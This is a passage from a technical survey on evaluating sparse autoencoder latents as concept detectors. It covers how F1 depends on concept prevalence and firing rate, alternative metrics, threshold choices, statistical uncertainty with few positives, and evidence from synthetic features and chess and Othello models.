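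The choice of p₀ can also change which latent scores higher. Suppose a second latent fires less often than the one in the table, with a recall of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.0005. At a prevalence of 0.5, the latent from the table scores 0.94 and the second scores 0.67, but at 0.001 they score 0.15 and 0.50. Siblini and colleagues recommend a p₀ close to the natural prevalence, such as the average over the groups being compared. To see the worst case, they recommend the lowest prevalence expected in use.

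### The ceiling set by the firing rate

A second limit needs no information about the latent's errors. Let q be its firing rate. Dividing the count form of F1 by the size of the dataset gives

F1 = 2 × (share of examples with both latent on and concept present) / (p + q)

*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) puts this as the true-positive share over the average of the two rates. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of p and q, so

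F1 ≤ 2 × min(p, q) / (p + q)

A latent that fires on 2% of tokens can have an F1 of at most 0.04 / 0.42, or 0.095, for a concept present on 40% of them. It reaches that maximum when the concept is present every time it fires, which gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05.

A latent that fires less often than the concept occurs (q < p) can reach a required score t only if 2q / (p + q) ≥ t, which rearranges to q/p ≥ t / (2 − t). For a latent that fires more often, the same steps give q/p ≤ (2 − t) / t.

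| Required F1 | Lowest q/p | Highest q/p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 1.2 |

This limit on F1 can be calculated before any matching, because it requires only estimates of the concept's prevalence and each latent's firing rate. It also explains most of the failure at a prevalence of 0.001 in the three-dataset example. The latent fires on 1.09% of tokens, eleven times as often as the concept occurs, so its F1 can be at most 0.17. Its actual F1 is 0.15.

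Raising the activation cutoff lowers q, so it can help a latent that fires too often. There is no comparable fix for a latent that fires too rarely, because the cutoff can't go below zero. The ceiling assumes that precision and recall count the same units, so it doesn't apply directly when researchers count recall by protein domain, as Simon and Zou do.

### Latents that are on almost everywhere

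A latent that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the fraction of examples that contain the concept. Its F1 is therefore 2p / (1 + p), which Lipton and colleagues derived for an uninformative classifier. This score exceeds 0.5 when more than a third of examples contain the concept, and 0.8 when more than two thirds do.

A latent can benefit without firing on every example. If it fires at random on a share q of examples, its expected F1 is 2pq / (p + q). Flach and Kull's *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* uses this form of the earlier formula for blind guessing. The expected F1 is 0.01 when p and q are both 0.01, and 0.5 when both are 0.5.

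Some dictionaries contain latents this dense. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs, in which every latent is either 0 or 1. The most frequent latent in one of them fired on more than half of all tokens and had no meaning that they could identify. In the ordinary version, no latent fired on more than 10% of tokens. A latent that fires on half of all tokens has an expected F1 of 0.55 against an unrelated concept present on 60% of them, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5.

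The always-on score is therefore the baseline to beat, as Flach and Kull argue, but it is easy to overlook. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) used a language model to predict from a latent's written description whether it would fire, on sets balanced where possible. They describe an F1 of 0.5 as random performance, and 46% of their 16,384 latents scored below it. A coin toss scores 0.5 on a balanced set, but always answering "fires" scores 0.67.

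A latent can be useful even if its F1 is below the baseline. Boyd and colleagues compare three combinations of precision and recall that all have an F1 of 0.45, in a dataset where a third of the examples are positive. One is impossible, one is barely better than guessing, and one has good precision with modest recall. A latent with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 would be an example of the third. It is clearly informative, but its F1 is lower than the 0.5 of a latent that is always on.

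### Should the score depend on prevalence?

Several alternatives to F1 try to remove these effects. Flach and Kull rescale it so that detectors can be compared with the always-on baseline:

F1 gain = (F1 − p) / ((1 − p) × F1)

A perfect detector has a gain of 1, and an always-on detector has a gain of 0.5 at any prevalence.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the latent's on/off pattern and the labels. Unlike F1, it uses the true negatives:

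MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend MCC because F1 can be inflated on imbalanced data, while MCC is high only when a detector does well in all four cells of the count table. The clinical review *TRIAGE* notes that MCC also stays the same if "present" and "absent" swap roles.

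The table below gives all three scores for the latent from the three-dataset example and for one that fires at random on 90% of examples.

| Latent | Prevalence | F1 | F1 gain | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9, f = 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| r = 0.9, f = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| r = 0.9, f = 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Random, on for 90% | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

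For dense concepts, F1 gain and MCC both give a low score to a random latent that F1 rates highly. They are less helpful for rare concepts. F1 gain is close to 1 for almost any reasonable latent, and Siblini and colleagues consider the area under the corresponding gain curve hardly usable when positives are very rare. MCC falls as the concept gets rarer, much as F1 does, so it fixes the problem with dense concepts but doesn't make scores comparable across datasets.

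Whether that fall is a defect depends on what the score is for. If someone uses the latent to find the concept in natural text, 92% of its detections will be false at a prevalence of 0.001, and a score that didn't reflect this would be misleading. Flach and Kull favor precision for the same reason in web search, where most pages are irrelevant to any query. Siblini and colleagues add that in some applications, the score should reflect how hard detection is in a given dataset.

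Whether an SAE has learned a concept should not depend on how much unrelated text is in the test set. Recall and false-positive rate describe the latent itself. If a paper reports both, along with the concept's prevalence, readers can compute F1 for their own purposes.

A single F1 threshold for a whole list of concepts is harder to defend, because its difficulty depends on how often each concept occurs. To reach an F1 of 0.5, a latent needs a very low false-positive rate if the concept occurs on one token in ten thousand, but a latent that is always on passes if the concept occurs on half the tokens.

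### Why dense concepts are hard for one latent

Latents matched to sparse concepts usually fail on precision, because most examples are negatives and even a small error rate on them produces more false positives than true positives. When the concept is dense, the usual problem is low recall, since SAE training keeps most latents off most of the time.

The average firing rate in a dictionary is the number of latents active per input (L0) divided by the total number of latents. The SAE that Bouzid and colleagues trained has 256 of its 16,384 latents active at a time, so its average firing rate is 1.6%. A latent that fires at that rate can reach an F1 of at most 0.075 on a concept present on 40% of tokens. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, the average latent fires on fewer than one token in 100,000.

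These are only averages. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain in a forum post that the usual L0 penalty fixes the mean firing rate but not the spread around it. A few latents can fire very often if the rest fire less, and they will if this improves the reconstruction. The same can happen in TopK SAEs.

Because many frequently firing latents seemed uninterpretable, Smith and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the square of a latent's firing rate. The penalty largely eliminated latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens, but made reconstruction modestly worse. If no latent fires on more than 10% of tokens, no latent can reach an F1 of 0.5 for a concept present on more than 30% of tokens, or 0.8 for one present on more than 15%.

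An SAE can still represent a dense concept by dividing it among several latents. If n latents each cover an equal part of the concept, without overlap or false positives, each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/n, so

F1 = 2 / (n + 1)

If a concept's examples are split evenly among several latents, each with perfect precision, the F1 score of each latent is 0.67 for two latents, 0.50 for three and 0.18 for ten. The dictionary fully represents the concept, but a search for its single best latent reports a failure.

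Zhang and Wang call one form of this "feature sharding", where several latents have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts. In an SAE trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Yet adding either latent's decoder direction to the model's activations had similar effects on its next-word predictions. Across many SAEs, about a fifth of latent pairs with similar decoder directions fired at largely separate positions.

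### What dense latents respond to

Some latents fire often enough to match a dense concept. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are on for more than 10% of tokens, mainly in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B. To test whether such latents are an accident of SAE training, they removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents than the original, while removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparser latents had no such effect. The dense signal is therefore in the model. This doesn't show that each dense latent has its own meaning, and Sun and colleagues say they have explained fewer than half of them.

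The ones they did explain often fit yes/no labels poorly:

- Some track a quantity, such as the distance from the start of a sentence or the model's uncertainty about the next token. These signals have no natural point at which a concept becomes "present".
- Some follow whatever a text is currently about. One pair of latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues amplified such latents, a language model judging the resulting text could usually match it to examples from the same document. With examples from other documents, its verdict was "unclear" in 53–80% of cases.
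- In the model's final layers, some promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. A dataset that labels the current token would miss them.

The category closest to an ordinary labelled concept was "meaningful words", which combines nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. For many dense latents in early layers, this label predicted whether the latent was on with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For two yes/no variables, AUC is the average of the latent's precision and the share of "off" tokens that lack the label. A good AUC doesn't guarantee a match here either, because if both values are 0.8, F1 is 0.71 for a latent that fires on 30% of tokens but only 0.44 for one that fires on 10%.

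The language of a text is another dense concept, since it applies to every token. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) looks for language latents among those that fire on more than 10% of tokens in at least one language's corpus and in a minimum share of that corpus's examples. A latent that fires on 12% of French tokens and on nothing else would pass the 10% threshold, but its F1 for "French" is only 0.21 when each token counts separately. Its F1 could be far higher if each text counted once, because one active token would be enough to identify the language.

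Most dense latents also come in pairs that point in opposite directions, with one on when a signal is positive and the other when it is negative. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the two are never on together. It also reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points recover the same overall set of dense directions but divide it into different latents. A dense concept may therefore have a good match in one SAE and none in another trained on the same activations.

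## Setting the score a latent must reach

Researchers have to choose the score at which a latent counts as a match. Round thresholds such as 0.5 and 0.8 are common, but a latent can reach them and still be a weaker detector than its score suggests.

### What a required F1 lets through

Suppose a concept is present on 300 tokens, and four latents respond to it differently.

| Tokens on which the latent fires | Of these, with the concept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
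|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 300 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 450 | 300 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A latent with perfect precision can reach an F1 of 0.5 while missing two thirds of the concept, and one with perfect recall can reach it when two thirds of its detections are wrong. At an F1 of 0.8, both fractions fall to one third. In general, if the required F1 is t, neither precision nor recall can be lower than t / (2 − t).

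This minimum is also the IoU that corresponds to an F1 of t. *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-Measure* (Hand, Christen and Kirielle, 2020) recommends converting F1 to IoU, which it calls F-star, because some researchers find F1 hard to interpret. IoU is easier because it is a simple proportion.

### Weighing precision against recall

F1 gives the narrow latent that fires on 100 tokens and the broad one that fires on 900 the same score, although they are useful for different things. The F-beta score separates them:

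F-beta = (1 + beta²) × precision × recall / (beta² × precision + recall)

In terms of counts, this is

F-beta = (1 + beta²)TP / ((1 + beta²)TP + beta² × FN + FP)

A miss therefore counts four times as much as a false alarm when beta is 2, and a quarter as much when beta is 0.5. The narrow latent has an F0.5 of 0.71 and an F2 of 0.38, while the broad latent has an F0.5 of 0.38 and an F2 of 0.71.

Precision should weigh more when the aim is to confirm what a latent means. A latent that fires only on French text is informative about French even if it misses most French text. Recall should weigh more when the aim is to catch every case of a dangerous concept, such as requests for help with building a weapon, because a reviewer can dismiss false alarms but won't see the cases the latent misses. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) notes that these weights come from considerations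 outside the data, and Christen, Hand and Kirielle, in *A Review of the F-Measure*, warn that different measures can lead to very different choices of classifier.

Changing beta also changes which latents pass a given threshold. For a concept present on 20% of tokens, a latent that is active on every token has an F1 of 0.33 but an F2 of 0.56, so a threshold of 0.5 would exclude it under F1 and admit it under F2.

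### Where the required score comes from

The simplest rule is a fixed minimum F1, which lets readers compare studies that use similar data. Other protein studies have adopted Simon and Zou's threshold of 0.5. *PairSAE* (2026), for example, chooses latents and cutoffs on validation data, then counts the F1 scores above 0.5 on test data. But 0.5 has no special meaning in the F1 formula, and the same threshold is strict for a rare concept and lenient for a common one.

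Some researchers instead set a minimum precision and ignore recall. Work on board-game models, for example, requires a precision of 0.95. This suits SAEs that split a concept among several latents, because each latent can pass without covering the whole concept. However, a latent can also pass while covering almost none of it. A latent that fires on only one token has a precision of 1 if that firing is correct. If a latent's true precision is 0.95, the chance that all its firings are correct stays above 5% until it has fired on 59 independent tokens. The threshold is also too easy to reach for very common concepts, since a latent that fires at random reaches 0.95 if the concept is present on 95% of tokens.

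A third option is to require the latent to reach some fraction of a linear probe's score. A linear probe is a classifier trained with labels on the model's full activations, so its score indicates how well those activations can predict the labels. If the labels contain errors or the model represents the concept poorly, both the probe and the latent will score lower, and the required score will fall too.

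*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) compares single latents with probes in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. For helices and strands, two common shapes in proteins, the best single latents had F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.51, while the probes had 0.85 and 0.82. Both latents pass a fixed threshold of 0.5, but if the threshold is 80% of the probe's F1, the helix latent passes at 86% and the strand latent fails at 62%. A probe trained on all the SAE's latents together recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's F1 in the same part of the model, so the dictionary had kept nearly all the information about these shapes, even though no single latent held that much of it.

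*ESSI* (2026), a method for finding the latents that represent a visual concept, uses a similar rule to decide how many latents a concept needs. It keeps the smallest set, up to 64 latents, whose probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe trained on every latent. Any such fraction is easy to reach when the probe used for comparison is poor. If that probe has an F1 of 0.20, a latent with an F1 of 0.18 passes a 90% threshold even though it is nearly useless as a detector.

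The required score can also be set as a margin over the score of an uninformative latent. Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, accept a latent if its F1 exceeds that of an always-on latent by more than 0.2. This requires an F1 above 0.22 for a concept present in 1% of examples and above 0.87 for one present in half of them. For a concept present in two thirds or more, even a perfect latent fails, because it would need an F1 above 1. The choice of margin is also a judgement. Haque and colleagues call their threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and expect latents just below it to have meaningful correlations too.

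The reference can instead be an untrained dictionary, which often sets a higher score to beat. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compared a trained SAE with a "sign dictionary", which needs no training, at classifying texts using activations from Gemma 3 4B. At one layer, the best single unit had an accuracy of 0.795 in the untrained dictionary and 0.797 in the SAE. Training added almost nothing here, so an accuracy of 0.8 would be weak evidence that it had isolated the concepts.

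Researchers can also set no required score. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) ranks latent-label pairs by an F1 calibrated for prevalence, using Siblini and colleagues' method, and keeps a fixed number of the top pairs. This is practical when researchers have time to examine only a limited number of pairs, but it returns that number even if every match is poor. Klotz and colleagues average each concept's best F1 and subtract an untrained SAE's average. An average avoids treating 0.49 and 0.51 as opposite results, but doesn't show which concepts have a usable latent.

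### When a count and an average disagree

Counting the concepts that pass a threshold can rank two dictionaries differently from averaging their best F1 scores. In this invented example, each row gives each dictionary's best F1 for one concept.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Concept 2 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Concept 3 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Concept 4 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
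| Concept 5 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Concepts above 0.8 | 3 | 0 |
| Concepts above 0.5 | 3 | 5 |

Dictionary A ranks higher if the required F1 is 0.8, while dictionary B ranks higher at 0.5 and on average F1. A is better for someone who needs a few reliable detectors, and B for someone who wants at least a rough detector for every concept on the list.

Reporting the share of concepts that pass at each required score from 0 to 1 avoids having to choose one score. The share falls as the required score rises, and the area under this curve is the average best F1, because a concept with a best F1 of 0.84, for example, passes at every required score below 0.84, which is 84% of the range. A count at one threshold gives a single point on the curve.

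*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines "Coverage@τ", which can produce such a curve. It is the share of classes for which at least one latent has an average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) of at least τ. The paper uses two datasets, one with 151 classes and one with only 10, where a single class moves coverage by ten percentage points.

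### Network Dissection and its threshold of 0.04

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored individual units of image classifiers against labels and counted those that passed, before this method was applied to SAEs. It required an IoU of only 0.04, which is equivalent to an F1 of 0.077.

The Broden dataset merges several image datasets and has labels for 1,197 concepts, covering objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images. Each concept appears in at least ten images.

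Each unit in these networks produces a coarse map of activations over the image. Bau and colleagues used the top-0.5% activation cutoff described earlier, calculated for each unit over all map positions in the dataset. They enlarged each map to the size of the image, marked the area above the cutoff, and compared it with the labelled area for every concept. They calculated the IoU by dividing the total overlap across images by the total combined area, using only images with labels of the relevant category. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04. If it passed for several concepts, they kept the one with the highest IoU. They scored each layer by its number of "unique detectors", the number of different concepts its units matched.

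Bau and colleagues do not derive their IoU threshold of 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls it surprisingly low and notes that even the best units they display have an IoU of at most 0.30, equivalent to an F1 of 0.46. But an IoU of 0.04 means something different for pixels than for whole images or tokens, for three reasons.

A unit that marks 0.5% of pixels at random has an expected IoU below about 0.005 for any concept, however common, so an IoU of 0.04 is at least eight times the chance score.

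The activation cutoff also caps the IoU score at 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of pixels and below 0.04 for one that covers more than 12.5%.

Finally, a unit can detect an object without outlining it. If a unit marks a tenth of the dog's pixels in every picture of a dog, and nothing else, its IoU is 0.1, but it identifies every picture correctly. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), by the same research group, describes a unit that had an IoU of only 0.09 with labelled airplanes. A cutoff on the unit's peak activation still separated airplane images from other images with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) of 85.6%.

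None of this justifies an F1 of 0.077 when the labels apply to whole texts or images, where there is no outline to miss.

One experiment in the 2017 paper helps to show how good the labels that passed the threshold were. It used units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, that people had already found interpretable. Human raters looked at 15 images per unit, with the most strongly activating areas highlighted, and judged whether a label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Many of the automatic labels were therefore poor, especially for the simple colours and textures of early layers.

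In the other experiment, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing its 256 units with 256 mixtures of them. The rotation loses no information, but the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. At a threshold of 0.04, then, real units match far more concepts than random directions do. Still, 20% of the detectors remained, so a direction with no special role in the network can also pass.

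Bau and colleagues defend the threshold mainly on the grounds that they used it to compare networks. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) reuses the 0.04 threshold for chest X-rays on the same grounds. The stable ranking is good evidence for these networks, but dictionaries A and B show that rankings can change with the threshold, so each new comparison needs to be checked at other thresholds.

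*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, lists further biases. A unit for the legs of wooden stools may fall short of the required score because the nearest label is "chair", and counting unique detectors may favour larger networks. The activation cutoff also affects which concept a unit matches best. With a looser cutoff, units for horses and for paintings both matched the colour brown best.

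### How many labelled examples are enough

A measured score depends partly on which examples happen to be in the dataset. Suppose a latent never fires wrongly and has a true recall of 0.6, so its true F1 is 0.75. If the required F1 is 0.7, its measured recall must be at least 0.54. With ten positive examples, it must fire on at least six, and the chance that it fires on fewer can be calculated from the binomial distribution.

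| Positive examples | Detections needed | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 37% |
| 30 | 17 | 29% |
| 100 | 54 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 539 | 0.004% |

A latent that should fail can also pass by chance. One with a true recall of 0.45 has a true F1 of 0.62, but it has a 26% chance of passing when tested on ten positive examples.

The number that matters here is the number of positives, not the size of the dataset. A million tokens are of little help if only ten carry the concept. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a bound that makes this explicit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured recall differs from the true recall by no more than

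√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of positives. For precision, n is the number of examples on which the latent fires, and for IoU it is the number where the latent fires or the concept is present. At 95% confidence, the bound on recall is 0.43 for 10 positives, 0.14 for 100 and 0.04 for 1,000.

Yan and colleagues divide δ by the number of candidates to account for searching through many of them. For 10,240 latents and 1,000 positives, this raises the bound from 0.04 to 0.08. The bound is cautious, but it can help in choosing a minimum number of positives before the search begins. Estimating recall to within 0.1 for every latent in that dictionary requires about 650 positives.

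After the search, a confidence interval shows how much a particular score could vary. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (Lam, Gopal and Qian, 2023) recommends methods based on the Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that works well on small samples. One version computes the interval for IoU and converts both ends to F1. If the latent with perfect precision fires on 6 of 10 positives, its 95% interval for F1 is 0.48 to 0.91. If it fires on 600 of 1,000 positives, the interval narrows to 0.73 to 0.77.

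Their example is a text classifier with 77 true positives, 44 false positives and 10 false negatives. Its F1 is 0.74, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.80, so 87 positives are too few to tell whether it meets a required score of 0.7. *Statistical Formulas for F Measures* (2020) calculates that guaranteeing a narrower interval of ±0.02 for F0.5 in one application would take 16,667 examples.

Common approximate confidence intervals understate the uncertainty in small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated datasets of 3 to 100 examples and found that bootstrap intervals for F1, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, contained the true value too rarely. They recommend a Bayesian interval instead, which adds one to each of the four counts (TP, FP, FN and TN), draws many sets of rates from the corresponding Dirichlet distribution, and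 takes the middle 95% of the resulting F1 scores.

All these calculations assume that the examples are independent, but tokens from the same text are not. A thousand positive tokens from five documents may carry little more information than five examples. Bowyer and colleagues found that ignoring this clustering also made intervals too narrow. The same problem affects held-out tests, because a latent may pass the test on tokens from a document that helped to select it. *ESSI* avoids this by keeping all the patches of an image on the same side of the split.

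Confirming matches on held-out data removes many lucky ones, but it also rejects more real ones. Suppose each half of the data has ten positives and a latent must reach an F1 of 0.7 on both halves instead of just one. The chance of passing falls from 26% to 7% for a latent with a true F1 of 0.62, and from 63% to 40% for one with a true F1 of 0.75. Only more positives can reduce both errors at once. If no more are available, a researcher can call a match undecided when the interval around its F1 includes the required score.

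Plotting the number of passing concepts against the required F1 shows how much these uncertain cases affect the count. Dictionary B's five scores all lie between 0.72 and 0.76, so its count drops from five to zero as the required F1 rises from 0.7 to 0.8. With only ten positives per concept, sampling error alone could move any of those scores across the threshold.

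## Evidence from exact labels: synthetic data and board games

Even with plenty of examples, a latent can fail to match a concept because the labels are wrong. Synthetic data and board games avoid this problem because a program computes the labels exactly. In synthetic data, researchers choose which features are present and build the activations from them. In board games, the moves played so far determine what is on every square. Both can also supply as many examples as needed.

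### Building activations from known features

*SynthSAEBench*, by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, replaces the language model with a program that assembles activation vectors from 16,384 features. Each feature is a fixed direction in a space of 768 dimensions. The program builds an example in four steps:

1. It draws the features that fire. Each has its own base probability, from 40% for the most common down to 0.05% for the rarest, and random correlations make some features tend to fire together.
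2. It draws a strength for each of these features from a bell curve with a mean between 4 and 5, and sets negative draws to zero.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 family trees. A feature stays on only if its parent is on, and at most one of a parent's four children can be on, much as a dog belongs to only one breed.
4. It multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a small constant vector.

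On average, 34 features fire in each example. The 16,384 feature directions can't all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, so they overlap, and the average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 0.15. If a neighbour with that similarity fires with a strength of 5, it moves the activation vector 0.75 along the feature's direction, even when the feature itself is off. An SAE has to distinguish this interference from a weak firing of the feature itself.

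Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on this data, each with 4,096 latents. They deliberately used fewer latents than there were features, because SAEs for language models probably have too few as well. They paired each latent with the feature whose direction was most similar to its decoder direction, then averaged the latents' F1 scores at a cutoff of zero.

### The gap between latents and probes

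The best SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, with an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained on the same kind of activations. Matryoshka SAEs train nested parts of the dictionary (here the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, and then all 4,096) to each reconstruct the input separately, so that the earliest latents learn common, general features.

Label errors can't explain the gap, and neither can a lack of linear structure, since the program gave every feature a direction. But the comparison favours the probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the best of 499 cutoffs for each probe but fixed the cutoff for latents at zero. They also tested probes only on the 4,096 most frequent features, whereas a latent could be paired with any of the 16,384. Choosing the best cutoff for each latent too would show how much of the gap comes from the SAEs themselves.

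Better SAEs have since closed the gap. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a forum post by one of the benchmark's creators, describes leaving the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to try improvements in a loop. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day. One change added a second encoder pass that compares the first reconstruction with the input and corrects the activations.

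A commenter on the post reached 0.989 with a different method, which switches off any active latent that doesn't improve the reconstruction. This removed roughly a third of the active latents, which suggests that many of them had been false positives. The score is higher than the probes' 0.974, so a linear probe is a useful reference but not a strict upper limit. A linear probe detects each feature from a single weighted sum, while this method accounts for what the other active latents already explain.

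Good reconstruction by an SAE is weak evidence that its latents match concepts. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed the synthetic activations better than any other SAE type in the original study, but had poor F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features by reducing the number of dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better, but their F1 scores fell.

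### Why an AUC of 0.9999 says little about a rare feature

The probes had an average AUC of 0.9999 and an F1 of 0.974. AUC is the chance that a random example with the feature scores higher than a random example without it. When the feature is rare, the two scores can differ like this because false positives can be a tiny share of all the negatives, which barely lowers AUC, and still be numerous enough relative to the true positives to lower F1.

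Suppose a feature is present in 4,000 of a million examples. A probe with the reported average precision of 0.980 and recall of 0.968 finds 3,872 of them, misses 128 and wrongly flags 79 others. Its F1 is 0.974 and its accuracy is 0.9998, which matches the average accuracy reported for the probes.

Now suppose that 100 examples without the feature score higher than every example with it, and all the others without it score lower. AUC is 0.9999, because 100 is only 0.01% of the negatives. If 4,000 examples have the feature, the best cutoff gives an F1 of 0.99. If only 100 have it, the best cutoff gives a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, with the same AUC. Very poor detectors of rare concepts would therefore meet a required AUC of 0.99 or even 0.999.

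### More active latents raise recall and lower precision

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with an L0 between 15 and 45. As L0 rose, recall went up and precision went down, as also happens with language-model latents that detect a word's first letter. With 4,096 latents, raising L0 from 15 to 45 raises the average latent's firing rate from 0.4% to 1.1%. The extra activations are mostly weaker. Some are genuine firings, which improve recall, and others are interference, which lowers precision.

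Whether a concept has a match can therefore depend on the choice of L0. Suppose a latent in a sparse SAE has a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.70, and its counterpart in a denser SAE has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.95. Their F1 scores are 0.82 and 0.84, so both pass an F1 threshold of 0.8, but only the first passes a precision threshold of 0.95. It is worth trying SAEs with a different L0 before concluding that a dictionary lacks a concept.

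### Variable strength makes a feature harder to detect

In another experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave every feature's firing strength the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10. F1 fell for every type of SAE, even though the latents' directions generally became more accurate. They suggest that strong firings make a direction easier to learn, while weak ones become hard to distinguish from interference. A latent can therefore have the right direction and still miss many examples that contain its feature.

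Part of the drop at the upper end may come from the labels. The drawn strengths have a mean between 4 and 5 and a standard deviation of 10, so about a third are negative, and step 2 sets these to zero. By the benchmark's definitions, the label still marks such a feature as present, because it records the draw in step 1. But the feature adds nothing to the activations, so a latent that relies on its direction can't detect it. Even with perfect precision, that latent would have a recall of about 0.67 and an F1 of about 0.80.

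### What pairing by direction leaves untested

Unlike the usual search for the highest F1, pairing latents with features by direction doesn't use the labels, so a latent can't be chosen because of a lucky score. But this also means that the benchmark never tests that search. The latent whose direction is closest to a feature's may not be the one that detects the feature best, because the encoder determines when a latent fires, while its direction comes from the decoder.

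The improved SAEs had an average F1 of 0.97, but their decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.84 with the true features, up from 0.78. (Both sources call this measure MCC, but it is unrelated to the Matthews correlation coefficient.) According to *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, even a decoder trained on the features' true activations reached only about 0.87. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, a decoder can rebuild the input more accurately if each direction also captures a little of the features that have no latent of their own.

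The benchmark also averages F1 over latents, so features that no latent matches don't affect the score. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, at least 12,288 features are unmatched. If every latent perfectly detected a different feature, the benchmark's F1 would be 1. Averaging the best F1 for each feature instead would give little more than 0.25, unless the latents also happened to detect the remaining features.

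### Board positions as concepts

Board games let researchers choose the concepts first, then look for them in a network that learned its own features. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on two small language models that predict the next move of a game from a transcript. One model learned chess from 16 million human games, and the other learned Othello from 20 million games of random legal moves. In Othello, players flip each other's discs by trapping them between their own. Neither model is given the board, but linear probes can read the position from their activations almost perfectly.

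A program replays the moves and labels each position. The chess labels cover 768 concepts, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, such as "white knight on f3". The Othello labels cover 128, one for each player's disc on each square. Karvonen and colleagues looked only at positions where it was White's turn, because the models represent pieces as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as white or black.

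They measured how well a dictionary matched the whole list of concepts with a score called coverage:

coverage = average over concepts of the best F1 that any latent reaches

They tried ten activation cutoffs, from 0 to 0.9 of each latent's maximum, and the best was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. A second score, board reconstruction, measures how well the latents together reveal the position. It works as follows:

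1. On one set of games, find every concept that each latent detects with a precision of at least 0.95.
2. On new games, predict that a concept is present whenever at least one of its latents is on.
3. Compute F1 for the predicted board.

These were the best results for piece positions:

| | SAE on an untrained model | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
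| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

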